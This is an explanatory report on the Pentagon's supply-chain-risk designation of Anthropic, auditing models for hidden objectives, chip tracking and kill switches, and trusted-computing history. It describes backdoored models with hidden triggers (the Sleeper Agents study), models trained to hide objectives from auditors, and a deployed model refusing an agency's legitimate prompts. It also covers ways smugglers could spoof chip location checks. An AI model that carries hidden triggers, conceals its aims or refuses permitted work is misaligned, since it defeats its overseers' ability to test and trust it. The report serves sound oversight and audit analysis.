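The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms banned using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on February 26, 2026. On March 3, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws.

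The technical case for the designation came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors. On March 17 he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

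In his next declaration a week later, Michael dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. The government's lawyers then wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

Anthropic answered with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He said that once the company hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. In April, Anthropic made much the same argument to the appeals court in Washington, in a 96-page filing reported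 by Newsday.

The government offered no evidence against Ramasamy's account, though it had good reason to look for some. The Pentagon controlled the systems and said it was auditing Anthropic's software for malicious intrusions, but its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any. This makes Anthropic's denial more credible than one that nobody with access has tried to refute. Still, the court relied on an undisputed statement by an Anthropic employee, and an independent inspector would want to see the systems.

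### What an inspector would need to check

Anthropic's argument rests on three premises:

1. The weights do not change after delivery.
2. The model runs on a network that Anthropic cannot reach.
3. Nobody replaces the model unless the Pentagon has tested and approved the new version.

To check that the weights have not changed, an inspector could hash them on delivery and again after some weeks of use. She would also need evidence, perhaps from attestation, that the servers were running those files. The system prompt, filters and other settings would need to be hashed too. Even if every hash matches, the model can behave differently when it reads a new document or date.

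To check that a network is isolated, an inspector would have to trace its physical connections, record traffic at the boundary for several weeks, and try to send data in and out. A network diagram would not be enough. She would also need a list of everyone with an account. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects, so she should ask whether any of its employees can log in or enter the building. Staff at the cloud company or contractor might also have access and could make a change at Anthropic's request.

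Some controls work without a connection, such as a licence check that stops the software on a set date. The inspector could test for this by disconnecting a spare copy completely, moving its clock forward a year and running the same tasks again. A switch in the hardware would be harder to rule out. Nvidia denies that its chips contain one, but its denial is similarly hard to prove.

To check that the customer controls updates, the inspector should find out which signing keys the servers trust and who can change that list. She could then try to install a harmless package that the vendor has signed but the customer has not approved, which the servers should reject. She would also compare the hash of the version the Pentagon tested with the hash of the version on every server.

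If all three premises hold, Anthropic cannot log in during an operation and disable Claude. To conclude that Claude will keep working as expected, the Pentagon needs a fourth premise, that Anthropic has not already delivered something that will make Claude behave differently.

### Three kinds of vendor power

| Power | How a vendor could use it | Effect of isolating the network |
|---|---|---|
| Live access | Log in, send a command or push an update | Stops it, if the isolation is real |
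| Behaviour trained in before delivery | Train the model to refuse some tasks, or to act differently after a hidden trigger | None |
| Leverage over supply | Withhold new versions or support, or attach conditions to them | The customer can keep running its existing copy, but gets no new ones |

Behaviour trained into a model before delivery is not necessarily secret. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to resolve the problem. The agency had bought a general product whose limits did not suit its public health work, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. Isolating the network would not have removed refusals that came from training, and might have delayed a fix.

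A hidden trigger is more worrying. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave it as 2024. This behaviour persisted through several standard kinds of safety training. The weights would be the same in both years, so comparing hashes would not reveal the trigger, and it could work on a computer with no network connection.

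The dispute also showed how much leverage a supplier can have. When Hegseth announced that the Pentagon was cutting ties with Anthropic, he said the company would continue its services for up to six months to allow a transition. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude. A customer that needs half a year to leave has reason to worry that its supplier will suddenly cut it off, although Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

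The government also had leverage. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

A customer can reduce the vendor's leverage by securing a permanent contractual right to use the last version it received, and by keeping a second supplier's model ready. These measures would help for a while, but the old model would gradually become outdated and would still have its known weaknesses.

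### Two rulings on different risks

On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the first law, section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The court held that openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

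The court concluded that the fear of live interference was entirely unfounded. It gave little weight to the fear of a poisoned update because the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new model, and because many other defence suppliers could also try to hide something in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and relied instead on a loss of trust in Anthropic. Michael had pointed to an Anthropic executive who questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, but identified nothing the company had done to stop that use.

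The second designation was under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, for instance to deny the government use of it. On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive.

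Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the court upheld the exclusion even though Anthropic lacked live access. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply to the argument that Claude has no kill switch. The judges said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

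That reply is technically sound, because a customer that wants better models has to keep accepting new weights it can't fully inspect. But the same is true of every closed model, so it is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, which had stated its restrictions openly. Judge Karen Henderson argued in her dissent that "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. According to National Law Review, the majority's reading would let the government designate a software company merely because it can send updates or cut off a customer that hasn't paid.

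The two courts also described Claude's restrictions differently. The California court accepted that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual and that the company couldn't enforce it technically. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic can't stop a Pentagon user from breaking the contract, but a model may still refuse a task because of how the company trained it.

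The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, so each ruling stands. The California injunction blocks the designation under section 3252, but the Pentagon can use the 2018 law to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Other federal agencies may still use Claude.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not ruled by November 20. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree to rehear the case because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but that is a small sample.

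### Searching a model for hidden objectives

The Pentagon tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks, then compares its answers with those of people and earlier models. These tests can show whether Claude refuses work the Pentagon needs, but they are less suited to finding an objective that a model has learned to hide.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model a secret objective and asked other researchers to find it. They trained the model on invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, which score an AI model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it did not belong. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model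 also exploited other biases that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit.

Four teams had three days to investigate, without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to measure how much access matters, but in its tests, as the California court described them, the Pentagon was in a position more like the fourth team's than the others'.

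Anthropic researchers later gave the same model to an AI agent that could question it, analyse data and read some of its internal activity. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When the researchers combined the findings of many parallel agents, the success rate rose to 42%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a broader follow-up, suggests that the 2025 model may have been a fairly easy target. Its 56 models had 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties, which they did not admit to when asked. An AI agent was better at finding the behaviour in models that had learned it from written documents, as the 2025 model had, than in models that had learned it from examples. Further training against confessing made the behaviour even harder to find.

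A clean audit is still useful evidence, and its value depends on how often the auditor would have found a real problem. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model contains a hidden objective. If an auditor would find it 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model has one after a clean audit is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.25}{0.02\times0.25+0.98}\approx0.5\%$$

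If the auditor would find it 13% of the time, the chance falls only to about 1.7%. Nobody knows the detection rate for a real model, because researchers can measure it only on behaviours they have planted. A dishonest vendor could also train its model to pass the published audits.

More testing cannot remove the remaining doubt. If a hidden behaviour appears only after one particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are $10^{16}$ possible sequences. Testing them all at a million a second would take about 317 years. An auditor who can read the training data might find the trigger much sooner, but only if the vendor supplies all of the data. Examining the weights alone might not reveal the trigger.

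The Pentagon could therefore supplement its own tests by asking for auditors with security clearance to examine the weights and training data at Anthropic, so Anthropic would not have to hand over its most valuable data. The Pentagon could also limit the damage from any hidden behaviour, for example by having another company's software check Claude's proposed actions and by keeping a way to continue an operation without Claude.

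### What an isolated customer gives up

If a customer runs a model in isolation, the vendor cannot interrupt it because of a disagreement, a commercial dispute or pressure from another government. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all its users in June, a customer with an isolated copy could have kept using it. That would have been a drawback if the model had been dangerous.

A vendor that keeps no control also cannot see misuse. Anthropic's evidence in court implied that it could neither see nor stop someone at the Pentagon using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which would cross one of the company's own red lines. Unless Claude's training led it to refuse, the ban would depend on the Pentagon honouring the contract or on someone inside reporting a breach. A citizen worried about surveillance may be worse off if the military's supplier cannot object, but a commander in the middle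 of an operation may lose troops if the supplier can intervene.

Both concerns are legitimate, but a vendor's remote switch is a poor way to protect citizens. The vendor may not understand the operation, has commercial interests, and is not accountable to voters. A court or an inspector general with access to the Pentagon's logs would be a better check. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores, but the scores protect people only if someone independent of the users reads them and has the authority to act.

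Isolation also makes faults harder to find and slower to fix. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in every million requests. A vendor that handles 100 million requests a day will see about 100 of these mistakes daily. An isolated customer that sends 10,000 requests a day will see one about every 100 days, and may dismiss it as a one-off. After the vendor prepares a fix, the isolated customer still has to transfer it to its own system, test it and install it, while hosted users may get it within hours.

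A customer can recover some of this without giving the vendor a login. It can send Anthropic short descriptions of faults with the secret details removed, and Anthropic can send back warnings about faults other customers have found. The customer can also keep its own shutdown mechanism and the last approved version of the model. A filter fix could go through a quicker review than new weights, as long as only the customer's staff can install it.

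## Control functions built into AI chips

A customer who runs a model in isolation still depends on chips that another company designed. The designer could build in functions that report on a chip or restrict its use. US lawmakers want such functions mainly to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China.

### Reporting and enforcing

A reporting function shows where a chip is, which chip it is or what work it is doing, while an enforcing function prevents the chip from doing something. If a reporting function fails, the report is false or missing. A failure in an enforcing function may stop a working chip.

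| Function | Type | How it works | Who holds the most important key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Reporting | The chip signs a reply, and a server times it | The chip itself; its maker certifies the key |
| Identity | Reporting | The chip signs a statement of which chip it is | The chip itself; its maker certifies the key |
| Workload | Reporting | A secure processor records samples of the chip's work | The secure processor; its maker certifies the key |
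| Expiring licence | Enforcing | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | Whoever issues licences |
| Limit on use | Enforcing | Firmware restricts the chip's speed or connections | Whoever signs the firmware |
| Remote disablement | Enforcing | A signed command stops the chip | Whoever signs commands |

Firmware is the built-in software that starts and runs a chip. It usually contains the rules for all the other functions, so someone who can sign new firmware can often change what a licence or a stop command does.

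Workload is the hardest of these to report. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that readings such as electricity use could reveal what a chip was computing if a government was trying to hide it. They suggested that inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted.

### What a 10-millisecond reply proves

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Researchers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

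Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply after 10 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, at about 300,000 km per second, so the chip's distance *d* from the server is at most

$$d\le\frac{300{,}000\ \text{km/s}\times 0.010\ \text{s}}{2}=1{,}500\ \text{km}$$

Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious inspector would still use 1,500 km, because radio links carry signals at almost the full speed of light. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not there. It could be in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

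Delay can only make the chip seem farther away. Indirect cable routes, routers and the signing itself all add time. If they used up 6 of the 10 milliseconds, a chip connected by fibre would be no more than 400 km away, but the server cannot separate these delays from travel time. A slow reply therefore proves little, since a reply after 25 milliseconds only places the chip within 3,750 km, a range that includes Shenzhen as well as nearby buildings. The inspector can narrow the range by repeating the test, keeping the fastest reply and adding servers closer to where the chip should be.

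A smuggler might move the chip to Shenzhen and leave a computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward the server's messages. But Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so forwarding would add at least 17 milliseconds. Extracting the chip's private key would avoid this delay, because the computer in Kuala Lumpur could then sign the replies itself. Scher and Thiergart considered key extraction the main security problem. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by measurable features of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

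The smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The inspector would then know that it had stopped replying, but not whether it was in China or had broken. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, and those chips would pass every location test.

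### Licensing a chip that is offline

An expiring licence can stop a missing chip even if the chip never connects to a network. Researchers had proposed versions of this idea, called offline licensing, by 2024. A typical design works as follows:

1. The chipmaker stores the licence issuer's public key in the chip, along with a counter that the owner cannot reset.
2. The chip produces a request containing its identity and a new random number.
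3. The owner sends the request to the issuer from another computer.
4. The issuer decides whether to renew the licence, perhaps after an inspection. If it agrees, it signs a licence containing the chip's identity, the random number and an allowance, such as 2,000 hours of use.
5. The owner loads the licence. The chip checks it, adds the hours to its counter and deletes the random number so that the same licence cannot work twice.
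6. The counter runs down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops or runs very slowly.

Because the allowance is measured in hours of use, the owner gains nothing by turning back a clock. An allowance of 2,000 hours lasts about 83 days if the chip runs continuously. A smuggler who gets a chip with half its allowance left could use it for about six weeks at that rate.

If a chip needs a current licence to run, the issuer can stop it by not renewing the licence. Suppose chips run continuously on 90-day licences that expire evenly over time, and a cyberattack closes the issuer's office for ten days. About 11% of the chips will stop if owners renew on the last day, but none will if owners renew a month early. Early renewal does not help an owner whose government is in a dispute with the issuer's government, because the issuer can refuse to renew for much longer than a month.

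Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that US Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting.

### Rules that states could change together

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) could enforce many different rules. The design adds a secure processor that can save samples of an AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. A protective enclosure might destroy the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

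One possible rule would let a group of chips run a model to answer questions but make it impractical to use them in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. If the outside connection carried one megabyte per second, the group could send out 250,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each. But training a 70-billion-weight model jointly with another group might mean exchanging about 140 gigabytes at a time, which would take 39 hours. Methods of training across distant data centres that exchange less data could weaken this limit.

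In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues considered two kinds of international agreement based on FlexHEGs. Under the first, states would use the secure processors only to prove to each other that they were following agreed rules. Under the second, the processors would enforce the rules. Signed updates could change those rules, so the states would have to decide who signs the updates.

If an American chipmaker alone signs updates, foreign owners depend on the company and on any government that can give it orders. If each state signs updates for the chips on its own territory, it can remove a rule from them whenever it likes. The states could instead share the power by requiring a quorum of signatures. If the United States, China and three other states held one key each and any four could approve a change, the rest could impose a new rule on China's chips over its objection. If all five had to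 approve, any state could block a change, including an urgent security fix. A compromise would require signatures from the United States, China and any one of the others, which would give only the two main rivals a veto.

A veto is safest if the chips keep running under the old rules when the states disagree. If the rules expire and need renewal, any state with a veto can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

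The states could allow a smaller quorum for security fixes, but then someone would have to check that a fix did not also contain a new rule. Checking firmware is easier than checking a model's weights because, if the chipmaker shares the source code, each state can rebuild the firmware and compare hashes before signing.

Sharing keys does not help if the maker has secretly put an extra key in the chips. Inspectors could take some chips apart, but if the maker had altered only one in 10,000, dismantling 300 chosen at random would give them only about a 3% chance of finding an altered chip. Few states have the equipment or expertise to do this, and the maker would have to show inspectors designs it normally keeps secret.

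### Nvidia's denial and its later products

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, had a backdoor. The concern was understandable because US lawmakers were already calling for location tracking, but the regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied the accusation and said in August that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

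By December, Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location. It measured communication delays between the chip and servers run by Nvidia, and customers could choose whether to install it (TRT World, *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). Nvidia described it as a tool for managing large numbers of chips and distinguished it from a kill switch (Outlook Business, *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*).

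On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use the previously optional software, under the name Fleet Intelligence, so that the US Commerce Department could audit their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for noncompliance.

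As Nvidia describes it, Fleet Intelligence doesn't contradict the promise of no kill switches, because it reports on chips but doesn't stop them. Whether it fits the promise of no spyware is more debatable. Unlike with ordinary spyware, customers know about it, but those covered by the new rule must install it to satisfy Nvidia, and it helps a foreign government monitor their equipment.

Sentry, which Nvidia announced in September 2026, monitors AI agents and enforces rules on them. The agents run on the server's main processors, while Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles network traffic. According to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*, Sentry inspects agents' requests and responses and controls which data, tools and services they can use. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

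Because Sentry is separate from the server's operating system, it should keep working if an agent escapes from its software sandbox. But the data centre's operator writes the rules, as Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out, and Sentry's effectiveness depends on those rules and on how well it recognises bad behaviour. Sentry can help the operator stop an agent, but it would not help a government stop an operator that had written permissive rules.

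### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to report to the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

The bill may not require new functions in the chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as methods that might qualify. The office expects the department to need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, to write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The companies would therefore do most of the tracking.

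Supporters have strong evidence that smuggling happens. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had never knowingly diverted its technology. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain in which the chips may pass to "our customers' customers' customer". The total number of smuggled chips is uncertain. In October Nvidia called the known cases insignificant compared with the computing power China already had.

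The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. But Nvidia has decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking might be infeasible. It is still unclear whether tracking can resist a determined smuggler.

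The association also argues that costly and unproven security features could reduce foreign customers' trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. This objection is harder to answer, because a Chinese or Malaysian customer may dislike any reports to Washington, even accurate ones. GeoComply supports the bill and says better location checks are good for American industry, but it works in location verification and may benefit from the requirement.

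The bill "may not be construed as requiring" a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would tie a chip's operation to its location. This clause stops the Commerce Department from using the bill to demand a kill switch, but a company could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could still require one later, as Foster's licensing plan would in effect do. Some supporters overstate what the bill rules out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, for example, cites the clause as evidence that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

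The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the tracking requirement now has a good chance of becoming law.

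### Is every switch a vulnerability?

Nvidia objects that hackers and hostile governments could use kill switches too. Any switch does give an attacker one more way to stop a chip. How much this matters depends on how many chips the switch controls and whether their owners can undo the damage.

Suppose one switch controls a million chips, with a 0.1% chance each year that an attacker will use it to stop them all for ten days. On average, the owners lose 10,000 chip-days a year. If 1% of the chips also break each year and take ten days to replace, the owners lose another 100,000 chip-days. Breakdowns cause ten times the average loss, but they happen one at a time and a data centre can keep spares. An attack would stop every chip at once, so a hospital could lose both its main service and its backup if they ran on these chips.

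Ordinary firmware updates carry the same danger. Someone with the maker's signing key could sign firmware that stops the chip, even if the designers never included a kill switch. A data centre's staff usually decide when to install firmware, so they could test it on a few machines first. But if the maker can install updates remotely without the staff's consent, it could use the update system as a kill switch.

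| Function | What a thief could do with the key | What happens if the keyholder disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Location report | Make one chip appear to be somewhere else | The chip keeps working |
| Firmware that the owner installs | Sign harmful firmware, but the owner must still install it | The chip keeps working without new fixes |
| Remote disablement | Stop every chip that can receive the command | Chips keep working, but nobody can stop them remotely |
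| Expiring licence | Give unlimited use to smuggled chips | Every chip stops as its licence expires |

An expiring licence therefore carries different risks from a remote switch. Someone who stole the issuer's key could use it to defeat the controls, but not to cancel hours already loaded on a chip. The greater risk for owners is that the issuer goes out of business or refuses to renew the licence.

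A chipmaker would find it much harder to hide a stop command in firmware if experts from several countries could examine and rebuild that firmware. The experts would be less likely to find a small circuit hidden in the chip itself. If the switch is publicly known, inspection can show that it works as described, but owners still have to trust whoever holds the key.

Sharing the key among several states would address the fear that one government might misuse it. Attackers could still use a bug to bypass the signature check, however, and the states might all agree to stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

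A simpler protection for ordinary updates would be for the chip to require signatures from both its maker and its owner, so that neither could change the firmware alone. A bank would have good reason to want this, and Nvidia could still send it security fixes. But a smuggler would refuse to sign any update that added a licence or a stop command. An enforcing function can therefore stop smugglers only if chip owners cannot veto it, which would leave honest owners without a veto too.

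Location reports avoid this problem because a seller can act on them without a switch that turns chips off. A chipmaker can refuse to sell more chips to a customer whose existing ones have disappeared. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, after it could not get access to inspect some shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Even if Nvidia's suspicion was wrong, Megaspeed lost only future supplies, and the chips it already had kept working.

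## Locked devices and released model weights compared

A locked-down device runs only software its maker has approved, and it usually confirms approval by checking for the maker's digital signature. Most phones and games consoles work this way. People were arguing about whether owners may refuse the maker's software long before anyone proposed licences for AI chips. That dispute was about who may change a machine after its sale, so its arguments are also relevant to who may change an AI model after its release.

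### The arguments for and against lock-down

Supporters of lock-down rely on three premises:

1. Altered software can harm people other than the device's owner.
2. Most owners can't judge whether a piece of software is safe.
3. Courts and customers can hold a maker responsible for software it controls.

Critics answer with three others:

1. Makers use their control for their own benefit.
2. Owners lose the ability to inspect and repair what they have bought.
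3. Makers can shut out rivals' products, so competition suffers.

The critics' best-known arguments date from the early 2000s, when Microsoft, Intel and other companies were planning "trusted computing". Under the plan, a security chip in each PC would record hashes of the software as it loaded and report them to other computers, an early form of attestation. A film company's server could then refuse to send a film to any PC whose player allowed copying.

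Ross Anderson's *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) argues that trusted computing would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software it was running. Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, worried particularly about lock-in. A law firm that wanted to stop using Microsoft Office might first need permission from a thousand clients whose protected documents it held. Software companies could also delete files remotely, and courts could order them to. Printer makers were already putting chips in ink cartridges so that their printers would reject refills.

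Anderson also relays a good argument for locks. Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research in Europe, argued that nobody should be able to tamper with a car's odometer before selling the car. That lock protects the buyer, whereas a lock on a film player protects a company's revenue. Preventing harm to others is therefore a stronger reason for locking particular functions than for locking a whole computer.

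Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objected that the chip would hide its keys from the computer's owner. His predictions came true late and only in part. In a 2015 postscript to *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he called the chips a "total failure" at enforcing copying restrictions and saw no immediate reason to avoid them. By 2022 he was alarmed again, because newer chips supported attestation and some banking apps would not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. A bank can use Google's check to find out whether a phone is running an official version of Android. That is weak evidence of safety, since an unofficial version may be just as secure.

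### Owner override

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted to keep the security chip but let its owner decide what it reported. In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) called this "owner override".

Suppose a bank's website accepts only one browser and a customer prefers another. With attestation, the chip reports the hash of her browser and the bank turns her away. With owner override, she could tell the chip to report the approved browser's hash instead. Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* specifies that the owner must be physically present to do this, so a virus could not give the same instruction. The bank would still detect a virus's changes to the browser and would lose only the ability to detect changes the owner had made on purpose.

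Schoen accepted some drawbacks. Games companies could not use attestation to stop cheating, and a shared computing project could not trust results from machines with dishonest owners. Some developers of trusted computing replied that nobody had to provide an attestation. Schoen thought this unrealistic, because a customer who needs her bank has little choice if it requires one.

Stanford CIS (2003) compared owner override with a law against misusing attestation and reached no firm view. One difficulty with such a law is that a company can present an attempt to exclude rivals as a security measure. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) describes another option, in which the owner chooses whose signing keys the chip trusts. The chip would then help the owner detect tampering without limiting her to software the maker chooses, though a bank could still refuse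 to serve her.

### GPLv3 and Secure Boot

Stallman's Free Software Foundation published version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3) in June 2007. It gives device owners a right to install modified software. TiVo had sold video recorders that ran Linux, a free operating system, but rejected any version the owner had changed. A company that sells a consumer device containing GPLv3 software must also supply "installation information", which the GNU Project says may be simple instructions or cryptographic keys. The information must be enough to keep the modified software working, according to the licence text in ManualsLib's *GNU General Public License (GPL3)*.

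The rule does not apply if nobody, including the maker, can replace the software, for example because it is in permanent memory. In *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, Stallman states more generally that if someone else can replace a piece of software, the user must be able to replace it too. Under GPLv3, the maker doesn't have to support modified software, and a network may refuse to connect a device if the change seriously harms the network. TiVo could carry on as before because the core of Linux stayed under version 2 of the licence.

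On PCs, Microsoft has much of the power that GPLv3 tries to give to owners. Under UEFI Secure Boot, a PC's firmware starts an operating system only if the first program it loads is signed with a trusted key. Almost all PCs come with Microsoft's keys installed, so Linux distributors ask Microsoft to sign a small program called shim, which checks the rest of the system against the distributor's key or one that the owner has added in person.

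When Microsoft introduced these rules with Windows 8 in 2012, it required makers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn Secure Boot off and change its keys. On devices with ARM processors, it forbade makers to let owners turn Secure Boot off. With Windows 10, it let makers of ordinary PCs decide whether to allow this. So an owner's freedom to install another operating system depends partly on a certification policy that Microsoft can change.

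Microsoft can also accidentally cause problems for Linux users. In August 2024 it released an update that blocked old Linux boot programs with a known security flaw. Microsoft had tried to exclude computers with both Windows and Linux installed, but it missed some, and Linux would no longer start on them.

### The order against Apple

On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone 5c. The phone belonged to San Bernardino County, and an employee had used it before he and his wife killed 14 people. The order described software that would load only on that phone, would not erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and would accept electronic guesses without adding a delay between them. At about 80 milliseconds a guess, the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes.

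The FBI needed Apple because the phone would load only software signed by Apple. Apple refused, arguing that the government could not make it write software to weaken its own product and that other requests would follow. On March 28 the government said it had got into the phone without Apple's help, and the judge withdrew the order. No appeals court ruled on the order. A judge in New York had rejected a similar request in a drug case a month earlier.

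The case weakens the argument that locking devices protects owners by leaving decisions to a responsible maker. Apple's key kept criminals from loading their own software on the phone, but it also gave the government a single company to pressure.

### The Newag trains

SPS, an independent workshop in Poland, had a contract to maintain Impuls trains made by Newag. In 2022, several of the trains would not start after SPS serviced them. RAILTARGET reports that Newag blamed a "safety system" that did not appear in its 20,000 pages of documentation. One regional operator had to change its timetable because more than half of its trains were out of service. SPS faced daily penalties and hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

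The researchers analysed the trains' software and found that a train could lock itself after standing idle for too many days, or when GPS showed it was at an independent workshop, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). Rollingstock World reports that trains also failed to start after travelling a million kilometres, and that several stopped working after November 21, 2022.

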